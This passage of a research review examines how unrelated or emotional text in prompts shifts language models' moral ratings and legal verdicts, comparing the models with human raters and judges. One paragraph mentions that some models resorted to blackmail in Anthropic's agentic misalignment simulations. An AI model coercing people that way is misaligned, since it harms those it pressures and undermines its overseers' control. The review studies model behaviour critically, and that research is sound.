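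They conclude that unpleasant passages made the models more disapproving, because the verdict that everyone is to blame became more common. That verdict increased in all four models, but only by 1 to 4.5 percentage points compared with neutral passages. The other verdicts changed more, and in different directions. The two verdicts that blame the poster made up 25.7% of Qwen's total after neutral passages and 18.7% after unpleasant ones. Llama's figure also fell, from 39.9% to 34.8%, while Gemma's rose from 19.7% to 25.5%. Unpleasant text therefore made two of the three small models more lenient towards the poster, and Qwen became harsher towards the other person in the dispute.

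Neutral text again had a large effect. Qwen put the whole blame on the poster 48.5% of the time with no passage, 22.1% after neutral passages and 12.4% after unpleasant ones, so most of the drop appeared even with neutral text. Llama's numbers are harder to interpret because more than a quarter of its probability went to output outside the five verdicts even without a passage, and more than a third did after unpleasant ones. GPT-4.1's verdicts did not vary significantly with the kind of passage.

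The researchers also ran a classifier over the models' short explanations to identify the moral values in them, such as fairness or loyalty. These typically changed by less than 2%, even though the verdicts shifted.

### Pictures instead of stories

Shaw and colleagues repeated the forced choices with 30 photographs from a research collection, ten of each kind. They excluded pictures of people and animals, so an unpleasant picture might show rubbish and a neutral one a wall. Compared with neutral pictures, unpleasant ones lowered Gemma's score by 1.4 points in clear-cut cases and 1.6 in dilemmas. They lowered the score of a version of Qwen that accepts images by 0.5 points in clear-cut cases and 0.7 in dilemmas, but the drop in dilemmas was not significant.

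These effects are small, but they help show whether the drunk's bad behaviour explains the effect of the stories. Nobody in the photographs behaves badly, yet Gemma's score dropped by about two thirds as much as it did after the stories. For Gemma at least, unpleasant material has an effect even when nobody in it behaves badly.

### Whether the passages are irrelevant to a model

A model receives the unpleasant story and the moral case in one piece of text, whereas volunteers who fill in a questionnaire in a room with a bad smell have no reason to think the smell is part of it. Both passages address "you", and the word "Later" joins them, so the obvious reading is a single story about one person. The prompt then asks, "Which of the following would you do?", and a frightening encounter at a station might well affect what someone does next. Shaw and colleagues suggest that stories in the training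 data often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour. Qwen's reasoning that the user might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate was a sensible interpretation of the prompt.

The same doubt applies to other experiments with invented prompts. In the simulations for Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* research, some models resorted to blackmail. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company warns of a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect: the prompts put so many important facts side by side that the model may have been inclined to use them all. (Chekhov's advice was that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later.)

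A passage can also affect an answer without any such inference. Hila Gonen and colleagues named this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). For example, a model that reads that somebody likes yellow may then say he drives a yellow bus for a living. All the models they tested showed semantic leakage, and instruction-tuned models showed more of it. Berkay Köprü and colleagues found an emotional version in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025). Irrelevant sentiment in the prompt affected what the models wrote, and negative sentiment had a larger effect than positive, which matches the asymmetry in the results of Shaw and colleagues.

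Studies disagree on whether larger models leak less. Köprü and colleagues found less leakage in the larger models of a family, but a 2025 analysis by Smilga, cited in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), found more semantic leakage in larger models. Shaw and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and sensitivity to their passages.

An instruction to ignore irrelevant text can help separate inference from leakage. If a model uses the story because it seems to belong to the case, the instruction should stop it, but a mere association might persist. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* tested such an instruction on mathematics problems in 2023. Shaw and colleagues added one to the system prompt for the clear-cut cases. The table shows how many points lower the scores were after unpleasant passages than after neutral ones.

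| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In three models, the effect was similar in size with and without the instruction, but the instruction reduced Qwen's effect by more than three quarters, even though the paper describes the effects as similar. Most of Qwen's reaction therefore seems to have come from treating the story as part of the case. For Gemma and Llama, leakage or confusion is more likely. The test is imperfect because a model that considers the story morally relevant could obey the instruction and still use the story.

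Letting Qwen reason before answering worked even better. In a smaller test with 50 clear-cut cases, reasoning reduced the gap from 11.3 points to 1.2, which was no longer significant. Reasoning sometimes led the model to speculate about the user's mood, but it usually ended with the right answer.

The objection is weaker against the Norm Bank results, because somebody else performs the act there, and a bad smell that "you" noticed earlier is no evidence about whether that act was wrong. A model might still be predicting how an irritated person would judge the act. It would then be imitating the effect that the disgust researchers looked for in people, and its answers would be just as unfair to the person being judged.

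### Newer models and relevant emotion

Kilov and colleagues put the same 30 stories before 1,000 new cases and tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all at a high reasoning setting. They asked the models to list the morally relevant features of each case rather than give a verdict. They then used a program that turns text into numbers representing its meaning to score how similar these lists were to those for the same cases without a story, with 1 meaning identical.

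The lists' average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. Unpleasant stories changed the lists no more than neutral ones did, to within 0.01. The number of features changed significantly in most models, but it did so after both neutral and unpleasant stories. Kilov and colleagues' conclusions are more optimistic than those of earlier work, including their own *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which had placed the relevant features among irrelevant details.

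There are two reasons not to treat this as a failed replication. First, the question in the prompt was about "the following story", which marks the emotional passage as separate from the case. Second, a model can list the same features and still reach a different verdict by weighing them differently. In the Reddit task, verdicts shifted while the values in the explanations stayed the same.

Emotional details can also be relevant to the moral question. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added vivid details to the MoralChoice dilemmas, such as terrified screams, to show the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. They tested 22 models with this and two other kinds of added context. Most of the shifts were between 5 and 15 points towards breaking the rule. People who read the emotional versions shifted by 10.5 points in the same direction,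 which is hard to call a mistake because suffering is a reason to act.

Turning on reasoning changed these shifts only slightly, whereas it removed most of the effect of unrelated stories on Qwen. Although the two studies used different models and cases, the results fit the idea that reasoning helps a model ignore irrelevant text while still using relevant text.

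## Emotions written into the moral case

Shaw and colleagues put an unrelated story before the moral question. When people ask a chatbot for moral advice, the emotion is more often part of the case, as when the narrator acted in anger, regrets what happened or describes someone else's suffering. Saim and Jiang tested how a narrator's feelings change models' ratings, and Sauter and Schirmer tested descriptions of victims' suffering. Neither pair tried to induce a mood in the model.

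### One case with two feelings

Saim and Jiang used two sets of cases. The larger set contains 4,678 short descriptions of everyday conduct, originally from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Public agreement about the underlying norm is low in these cases, according to estimates in the dataset (Social-Chem-101). The other set contains 1,008 claims about fairness from the ETHICS benchmark. In one, the narrator says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary.

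For each case, GPT-5.1 chose one positive emotion (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and one negative emotion (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). It then added each emotion to the case with one of four templates:

- "Feeling [emotion], [situation]"
- "Out of [emotion], [situation]"
- "In my [emotion], [situation]"
- An adverb before the situation, such as "angrily" or "proudly"

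The researchers did not allow GPT-5.1 to give a reason for the emotion. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, then rated the original and the two new versions from 1 to 7.

In a made-up example, a model rates the original version of the puppy case at 5, the version with joy at 4 and the version with remorse at 6. The positive emotion shifts the rating by −1 and the negative emotion by +1. Shifts in both these directions occur in the real results, and they contradict the simple prediction that pleasant feelings make an act seem more acceptable and unpleasant ones make it seem less so.

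The paper's main text describes the three ratings as independent, but the rating prompt in its appendix presents all three versions together, with an instruction to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". This wording suggests that the emotion ought to matter. A model that would rate all three versions the same in separate conversations might rate them differently when comparing them. The measured shifts are therefore probably larger than those a user would get by sending only one version.

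### Shifts by model

The table gives the average shifts for the everyday cases. The last two columns leave out relief and remorse, for reasons explained below.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Positive, without relief | Negative, without remorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +1.24 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.60 | −0.68 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +1.24 | −1.46 |
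| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +1.01 | −0.38 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | +0.01 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.23 | −0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.90 | −0.04 |

Saim and Jiang's main finding is that positive emotions raise acceptability and negative emotions lower it, but only four of the seven models showed both effects. Qwen-3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B rated cases slightly more acceptable on average with a negative emotion, and Gemini-3-Flash rated them slightly less acceptable with a positive one.

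Emotional framing can change a model's individual ratings even when the average barely moves. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 on average with positive emotions, but the standard deviation of its shifts was 0.82, so many individual ratings must have moved up or down by a point. Gemini's shifts varied even more, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The paper describes both models as nearly immune, which is true of their averages but not of their answers to particular cases. Some of this variation may be noise, and having the models rate the original version twice would have shown how much. Llama-3.1-8B was the least predictable model. Its ratings fell by 0.52 on average with negative emotions, but they moved by at least 3 points in more than 20% of cases.

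The paper also concludes that smaller models are more easily influenced. The two smallest models had the largest shifts with positive emotions, but when the researchers repeated the test on cases with wide public agreement, Qwen-3-30B shifted more with positive emotions (+1.13) than the smaller Qwen-3-8B (+0.97). OpenAI and Google have not disclosed the sizes of GPT-5.1 and Gemini, so these two models can't be used to test this conclusion.

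### Why remorse helps and relief hurts

Remorse raised acceptability ratings even though it is an unpleasant emotion. Relief, though pleasant, often lowered them, and pride and joy also lowered them in some models. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows the narrator recognises a wrong, which often leads people to forgive. They argue that relief implies the narrator had expected trouble, perhaps from knowing the act was wrong.

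One of their examples fits a slightly different explanation. A parent writes, "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet." The relief may suggest that the parent acted for their own peace of mind rather than the daughter's good. In the version with sadness, the parent seems to have acted reluctantly, which makes a good reason more likely. Under either explanation, the model infers something about the narrator from the emotion rather than just matching pleasant words with high ratings.

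When the researchers removed relief and remorse, the average shifts fitted their main pattern better in every model. They take this as a sign that the pattern is robust, but removing the emotions that contradict a pattern will always strengthen it. Even without those two emotions, GPT-OSS-20B's average shift with negative emotions and Gemini's with positive ones were close to zero.

The averages also depend on how often each emotion appeared. According to the paper, GPT-5.1 used every emotion equally often. If so, remorse must have raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by about 2.8 points to move its average from −0.38 to +0.15, compared with 1.79 points on the cases with wide agreement. One explanation is that GPT-5.1 used remorse disproportionately often in the contested cases. In that case, a different mix of negative emotions could have made Qwen-3-30B's average negative.

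### Collapsed and reversed fairness claims

The fairness claims come in groups of four that differ only in the reason given. In one group, the narrator expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is her birthday, because his brother has died or because she cheated on him. The benchmark labels the first two claims reasonable and the other two unreasonable. The researchers added the same pair of emotions to all four claims in a group to test whether an emotion made it harder for a model to tell good reasons from bad ones.

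They calculated a gap for each group:

G = average rating of the two reasonable claims − average rating of the two unreasonable claims

A *contrast collapse* occurs when the emotion shrinks the absolute size of the gap. A *contrast flip* occurs when the gap changes sign. Suppose the reasonable dinner claims average 5.5 without an emotion and the unreasonable ones average 3.0, so G is 2.5. With anger, the averages become 4.0 and 4.5, so G is −0.5. This is both a collapse and a flip, because the gap is smaller and the model now rates the unreasonable claims higher.

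| Model | Collapse, positive | Collapse, negative | Flip, positive | Flip, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 51% | 11% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26% | 50% | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 52% | 40% | 18% | 19% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 26% | 44% | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 18% | 58% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18% | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 42% | 14% | 16% |

The paper reports flip rates of 3% to 18% for positive emotions and 4% to 20% for negative ones, but its table shows 3% for GPT-5.1 with negative emotions.

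Collapse rates are hard to interpret because any reduction in the gap counts, however small. Random changes to the ratings would shrink the gap about as often as they widened it, so a rate near 50% is no sign that emotion blurs the distinction. A flip is more serious, but it need not be a mistake, because the new order is compared with the model's original order and not with the benchmark's labels. A model that first got a group wrong and then got it right has therefore also flipped. The paper's formula also counts a gap that falls to exactly zero as a flip.

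The abstract says these flips reverse binary moral judgments in up to 20% of cases. That figure is the share of groups of four that flipped in one model with negative emotions, about 50 of 252. The models gave ratings on a scale rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so both averages in a flipped group can lie on the same side of the scale.

Some flips would happen without any emotion. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models each give moral verdicts on the same Reddit posts three times. Depending on the model, the verdict varied for 4% to 13% of posts. The task was different, but this result suggests that flip rates of 3% or 4% could be mostly noise. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B are high enough that the added words probably caused many of their flips, but it is unknown whether neutral words would have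 caused as many.

Negative emotions lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that negative feelings undermine good claims more than they discredit bad ones. A simpler explanation is that unreasonable claims already had low ratings and could not fall much further. Saim and Jiang use the same reasoning for positive emotions, which they say raised the ratings of reasonable claims less because those ratings were already high.

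### Four human raters

To compare the models with people, Saim and Jiang had four people each rate all three versions of 100 of the everyday cases, for 1,200 ratings in total. The table shows how far each person's average rating moved from the original version.

| Rater | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
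| Average | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The paper concludes that people's judgments, unlike models', do not shift systematically, and calls this difference an alignment gap. Four raters are too few to support this conclusion. The average rise with negative emotions comes mostly from rater 4, and would be 0.04 without that rater. Only one rater followed the main pattern, but three of the seven models did not follow it either. GPT-5.1's shifts (+0.12 and −0.24) were similar to rater 1's, and GPT-OSS-20B's went in the same directions as rater 2's.

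The results do suggest that some of the models moved further than people did. Five of the models moved further in at least one direction than any of the four people, and Qwen-3-8B moved much further in both. However, the models' averages come from all 4,678 cases, while the people's come from only 100.

Several emotions also moved people's and models' ratings in the same direction. Remorse raised the ratings of all four people, and so did compassion, by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. Pride tended to lower their ratings, as it did for most of the models. The clearest difference was for anger and disgust, which consistently lowered the models' ratings but had no consistent effect on people's. These results are rough, because six negative emotions were spread over 100 cases and each person saw each one only about 17 times.

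The researchers did not induce emotions in the raters, so the ratings can't show whether the raters' own moods would change their judgment. The raters also saw all three versions, which made it obvious what was being tested, so a person who believes that feelings should not matter could give the same rating three times. A better comparison would show each version to a different group of people, and to models in separate conversations.

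Models and people may also disagree about these cases for reasons unrelated to emotion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models matched human judgments only where people largely agreed. Saim and Jiang drew their 100 cases from the contested set.

### Whether a narrator's feelings are evidence

There are good reasons to think that a narrator's feelings are irrelevant to whether an act is acceptable, in which case every shift they cause in a rating is an error. The dog in the shelter stays there whether the buyer of the puppy feels joy or remorse. One can think better of the remorseful buyer as a person and still hold that the two purchases are equally acceptable. Stated feelings are also easy to fake. If writing "feeling remorse" raises a rating by a point, people who know which feelings to claim will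 be judged more leniently than people who don't.

On the other hand, feelings often reveal why somebody acted, and most people think motives matter. Two of the templates make this almost explicit, since "out of anger" states a motive and "proudly" describes how somebody acted. Saim and Jiang banned explanations to keep the emotion separate from the act, but saying that a parent cut off a daughter's internet "out of love" gives a reason for the act. Fear can suggest a threat that a one-line description leaves out. The rating scale also encourages such inferences, since a 7 can mean that the conduct is praiseworthy, and praise usually depends on motive. Courts similarly treat a defendant's remorse as relevant to the sentence.

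The second view is more convincing for the everyday cases, where the descriptions are so short that a reader has to guess at motives. It is much weaker for the fairness claims. An anniversary is an equally good reason to expect dinner whether or not the narrator is angry. Yet anger lowered the ratings of reasonable claims by 1.50 points in Qwen-3-8B and 2.02 in Qwen-3-30B, and shifts that large are hard to defend as sensible inferences.

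Giving the emotion an unrelated cause would help to separate the two explanations, much as a question about the weather did in Schwarz and Clore's experiment on life satisfaction. The narrator might write, "Feeling sad about last night's football, I am buying a purebred puppy." The sadness is then no evidence about the purchase, so if a model still lowers its rating, it is reacting to the emotional word rather than to what the word suggests about the buyer.

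### Confessing and self-defence

Narrators can also reveal their attitude by commenting on their own conduct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts made in early 2025 on the same Reddit forum and had Gemini 2.5 Flash make small changes to them. Some changes made the narrator self-critical ("I feel like I messed up here") or self-justifying ("I don't think I did anything wrong here"). In others, the narrator reported what friends thought or admitted to a pattern of similar behaviour. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault.

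Self-defence raised the share of verdicts that put the whole blame on the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault when the post ended with him asking whether he was wrong. After an edit replaced that question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. This is consistent with the lower ratings for pride and relief, since self-defence, pride and relief all suggest a narrator without regrets.

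The results for self-criticism are harder to reconcile with those for remorse. Changes meant to shift blame onto the narrator succeeded, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models treat self-criticism as an honest admission. So a narrator who feels remorse gets a higher acceptability rating, but one who admits to having messed up gets more blame. This may be because the two studies used different models and asked different questions. Another possible reason is that "I messed up" is already a verdict on who is at fault, which a model that tends to agree with users will repeat, while "feeling remorse" contains no verdict.

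Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also made trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story or adding an irrelevant sentence. These edits served as something close to a neutral control, which Saim and Jiang did not have.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit | 7.5% |
| Comment or added claim about who is to blame | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
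| Same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |

The comments changed only a few more verdicts than trivial edits did, and some comments added real evidence, such as a history of similar behaviour. The retold versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary, so the change in perspective may not be the only cause of the 24.3%. Even so, a narrator's comments affected the verdict far less than the form of the story or the position of the instructions did. Verdicts that nobody or everybody was at fault changed much more easily than the rest.

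### Feelings that the text only implies

Saim and Jiang contrast their results with an earlier study, which they say found that models overlook emotional cues that people rely on. In that study, *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave 10,826 Reddit posts to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared the models' explanations with the most popular comments.

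The claim about emotional cues comes mainly from one post. The narrator's 18-year-old sister has social anxiety and asks her to buy Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, from a shop. The narrator refuses because she thinks her sister should learn to talk to strangers. The top commenter calls the refusal "dangerously stupid" and argues that such a challenge might be fine for buying a coffee, but not when the sister's life could be ruined. Most models weighed the sister's need for support against her need to become more independent, and drew no conclusions from what she was trying to buy.

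This shows that the models missed something important, but it isn't clear that they missed an emotion, because the commenter's main point is what could happen if the sister doesn't get the pill. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, did blame the narrator for a lack of empathy. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post because it was short and divided the models, and they call for more work on whether the problem is common.

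They also trained classifiers to detect six moral themes in the explanations, including fairness, harm and feelings. The models mentioned feelings less often than the Reddit users did, and less often than any other theme. But when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku did mention feelings, they were much less likely to clear the narrator, in Claude's case by nearly 30%. This is only a correlation, and posts about hurt feelings may describe worse behaviour.

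The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. In one, readers had to work out how important a detail was, while in the other, GPT-5.1 named an emotion in the first few words. A model can easily miss what a story implies and still give too much weight to a feeling named in it. The models in the earlier study are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at noticing such details.

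### The suffering of the people affected

Sauter and Schirmer left the narrator's feelings alone and changed the facts around the choice. They started from 302 of the MoralChoice dilemmas and used GPT-4o to write up to three variants of each. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The variants changed one feature at a time:

- The consequence variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
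- The emotional variant adds the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help on a recording.
- The relational variant replaces the hostages with "your family".

The researchers measured the probability that a model would break the rule (here, "Do not kill") in each variant and subtracted the probability that it would do so in the original. They sampled 60 answers per version, using three wordings of the question and both orders of the options, which removes much of the noise from formatting. They acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, so there was no neutral variant. The emotional variants were about 12 words longer than the originals on average, which could have influenced the answers. Length is not a problem for the relational variants, which added only one or two words.

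In every case, breaking the rule would relieve the suffering described, so the results don't show that emotion generally makes models break rules. Vivid details about the harm done by breaking a rule might well have the opposite effect, as they did in some experiments on people.

For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of any dilemma. Their willingness to break the rule rose by 12.2 percentage points in the relational variants, 10.5 in the emotional ones and 8.3 in those about consequences. For most models, by contrast, the variants about consequences produced the largest shift. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that people respond intuitively to suffering and family ties, while models respond to reasons stated explicitly in the text. But the confidence intervals for the three human results overlap almost completely, so their order could be due to chance.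 Participants also had instructions to follow their gut feeling, which may have weakened the effect of consequences.

The researchers then tested whether the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments most also shifted the models' judgments most. For the emotional variants, the correlation ranged from −0.33 for Qwen3-4B to 0.61 for OpenHermes, a small model based on Mistral 7B. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only two of the 22 models had one that high.

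Much of this apparent disagreement may come from noise in the human data. About 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The standard deviation of the human shifts across dilemmas was about 15 points, so most of that variation could be chance. If so, even a model that responded exactly as people do would correlate fairly weakly with these results.

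The differences are clearer in individual cases. In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, some GPT and Claude models switched completely from one answer to the other when the text mentioned the "sleepless nights and anxiety" of those affected. In cases about assisted death, people became more willing to break the rule when the text emphasised the patient's agony, but most models' answers hardly changed. The researchers suspect that safety training fixes the models' answers on such subjects.

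Larger models responded more strongly to suffering, with an average shift of 9.2 points for those above 100 billion parameters and 4.6 for those below 10 billion. Saim and Jiang found the opposite for narrators' feelings. Larger models may be better at distinguishing relevant emotions from irrelevant ones, which would explain both results, but the group of large models consists of just two versions of DeepSeek.

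GPT-5.1, which was tested in both experiments, doesn't fit that explanation. It was among the models least affected by the narrator's feelings, but its ratings also shifted by only 3.7 points when the text described suffering. The human figure of 10.5 comes from a smaller set of dilemmas, so the comparison is rough. A model's ratings may be stable because irrelevant emotions don't affect them, or because emotion of any kind has little effect. An experiment with only one kind of emotional detail can't distinguish between these possibilities.

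### Turning the sensitivity up and down

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control these shifts by activation steering in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the model's internal activations for each dilemma with and without the emotional detail, and combined the differences into a single direction:

s = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here uᵢ is the difference in activations for dilemma i, and the weight wᵢ is how much more likely the detail made the model to break the rule. Dilemmas where the detail had no effect or the opposite effect got a weight of zero. While the model processed new dilemmas, the researchers added α times s to its activations at one layer and rescaled the result to the activations' original length. They tried values of α from −5 to 5.

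In 32 dilemmas not used to compute the direction, each unit of α changed the effect of the emotional detail by about 2.6 percentage points. Without steering, the detail made the model about 2 points more likely to break the rule. At an α of −5, the detail made the model an estimated 11 points less likely to break the rule than in the original dilemma. In dilemmas with no emotional detail, each positive unit of α made the model about 2.8 points more likely to break the rule.

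The researchers report that the model's other abilities declined modestly, by 1 to 3 points on three benchmarks. At an α of −5, its average score across the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark fell from 65.5% to 62.8%, but its score on the part about common-sense morality fell much further, from 70.8% to 58.6%. Two of the other parts could not have revealed any damage, because the model scored about 50% on them at every value of α, which is the score expected from guessing.

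Whether the direction represents sensitivity to emotion is also uncertain. The weights favour dilemmas where the model became more willing to break the rule, so the direction may partly represent rule-breaking. That would explain why subtracting it did more than cancel the effect of the emotional detail, and why adding it had an effect even without such detail. Dilemmas in which the suffering is a reason to keep the rule would test this. In those cases, adding the direction should make the model keep the rule more often if it represents sensitivity to suffering, and less often if it represents rule-breaking.

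## Appeals to sympathy and remorse in legal verdicts

The law often settles whether remorse should affect a judgment, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether it makes buying a purebred puppy more acceptable. Judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards the people before them, as Rachlinski notes in *Heart Versus Head* (2015). A defendant's regret may affect the sentence, but it has no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime. So if researchers change only how likeable a defendant is and the verdict changes, there has been an error by the law's own standard.

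### Two generals, one case

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to decide a fictional appeal, closely based on a real case, at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Both sides accepted the facts and disagreed only about whether the law requires such help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution conceded that the general had to go free if the law does require this.

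Some of the judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who later joined a reconciliation commission and expressed "deep regret at all bloodshed in this tragic war". The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who told the trial court that his "only regret" was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Each judge also received an earlier decision by the same tribunal that either required specific direction or rejected that requirement. Both precedents were weak because lawyers could argue that the tribunal had made its statement about specific direction in passing or that the facts were different.

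The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction, counted from the individual decisions in the study's *Online Appendix*. The figure for the last group follows from the published results, since a gap of 45 percentage points among 31 judges is possible only if all six upheld the conviction. (The study's abstract counts 32 judges, but later papers count 31.)

| Defendant | Precedent for acquittal | Precedent for conviction | Total |
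|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (regretful) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 14 (86%) |

The precedent made no detectable difference. Judges upheld the conviction slightly more often when the precedent pointed towards acquittal (9 of 14) than when it pointed towards conviction (10 of 17). In a survey, law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

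Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character. The appendix contains one partial exception, in which a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction referred dismissively to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

The size of the gap is uncertain because three judges voted to acquit but then gave reasons for convicting, so they seem to have entered the wrong decision. Correcting those votes would narrow the gap to about 40 points. Besides regret, the two generals differed in nationality and career, and the prosecution's brief against Vuković had an extra paragraph urging the court to "make a strong statement". The experiment can't show which of these differences influenced the judges.

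Larger experiments found much weaker effects of sympathy. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, analysed decisions on the same case by 299 judges from seven countries, including the Americans. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction only 9 percentage points more often than Horvat's, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the gap among the American judges was about 45 points, the gap among the rest was only about 5. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. Like the first experiments on disgust, the small first study probably overestimated the effect.

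### GPT-4o as the judge

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, with the same two generals and the same two precedents. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The American judges had shown the opposite pattern. GPT-4o's decisions resembled those of 91 students from elite US law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), where the precedent also influenced decisions and the general's character did not.

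Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic details but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The first version of their paper reports "little success" with such prompts, and the revised version reports no success.

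This result differs from the everyday cases, where a word such as "remorse" or "anger" shifted many models' ratings. One likely reason is that somebody rating the purchase of a puppy has no rule to apply, whereas the appeal depended on a single legal point to which the general's regret was irrelevant. The result also fits the studies of shopping and exam questions, where emotional text had less effect when the task left less freedom.

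Posner and Saran write that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. This is debatable, because neither precedent settled the matter. Three of the judges who upheld the conviction despite a precedent for acquittal made the respectable legal argument that the precedent's wording was "dicta", remarks that do not bind later courts. A model that follows whichever weak precedent it receives is more predictable than these judges, but not necessarily more correct.

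Posner and Saran's follow-up with GPT-5 used a case in which the judge has to decide which jurisdiction's law applies. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, says that human judges decided inconsistently and sometimes made errors, while the AI applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. Extra-legal details therefore did not affect the AI's verdicts. But the human judges, who came from Klerman and Spamann's study, showed no sympathy effect either. The follow-up therefore confirms that the model sticks to rules, but not that it resists an appeal that would have moved a person.

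### Defendants who speak to a jury

Jurors have more freedom than judges. In an 1897 opinion quoted by Rachlinski, an American court wrote that "tears have always been considered legitimate arguments before a jury." Some lawyers now rehearse their cases in front of simulated jurors, so it is useful to know how models acting as jurors react to a defendant's plea.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (Wu, 2026) tests how a defendant's statement affects language models' verdicts, using a benchmark called JuryBench. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 fictional disputed criminal cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each case has two alternative defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. GPT-5.4 also wrote a courtroom statement of about 15 sentences for each defendant. Twenty models each played 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.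 Each juror chose a verdict from a list of possible charges, once with the statement and once without it. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the full design would produce 480,000.

A legal expert rated the severity of every charge from 0 (not guilty) to 15. The *statement effect* is

severity without the statement − severity with the statement.

If a juror convicts the defendant of an offence rated 9 without the statement and one rated 6 with it, the effect is +3. A negative effect means that the statement made the verdict worse for the defendant. The table gives the average effect for six of the models and the share of verdicts that changed in each direction.

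| Model | Average effect | More lenient | Harsher | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7% | 7% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11% | 19% | 70% |

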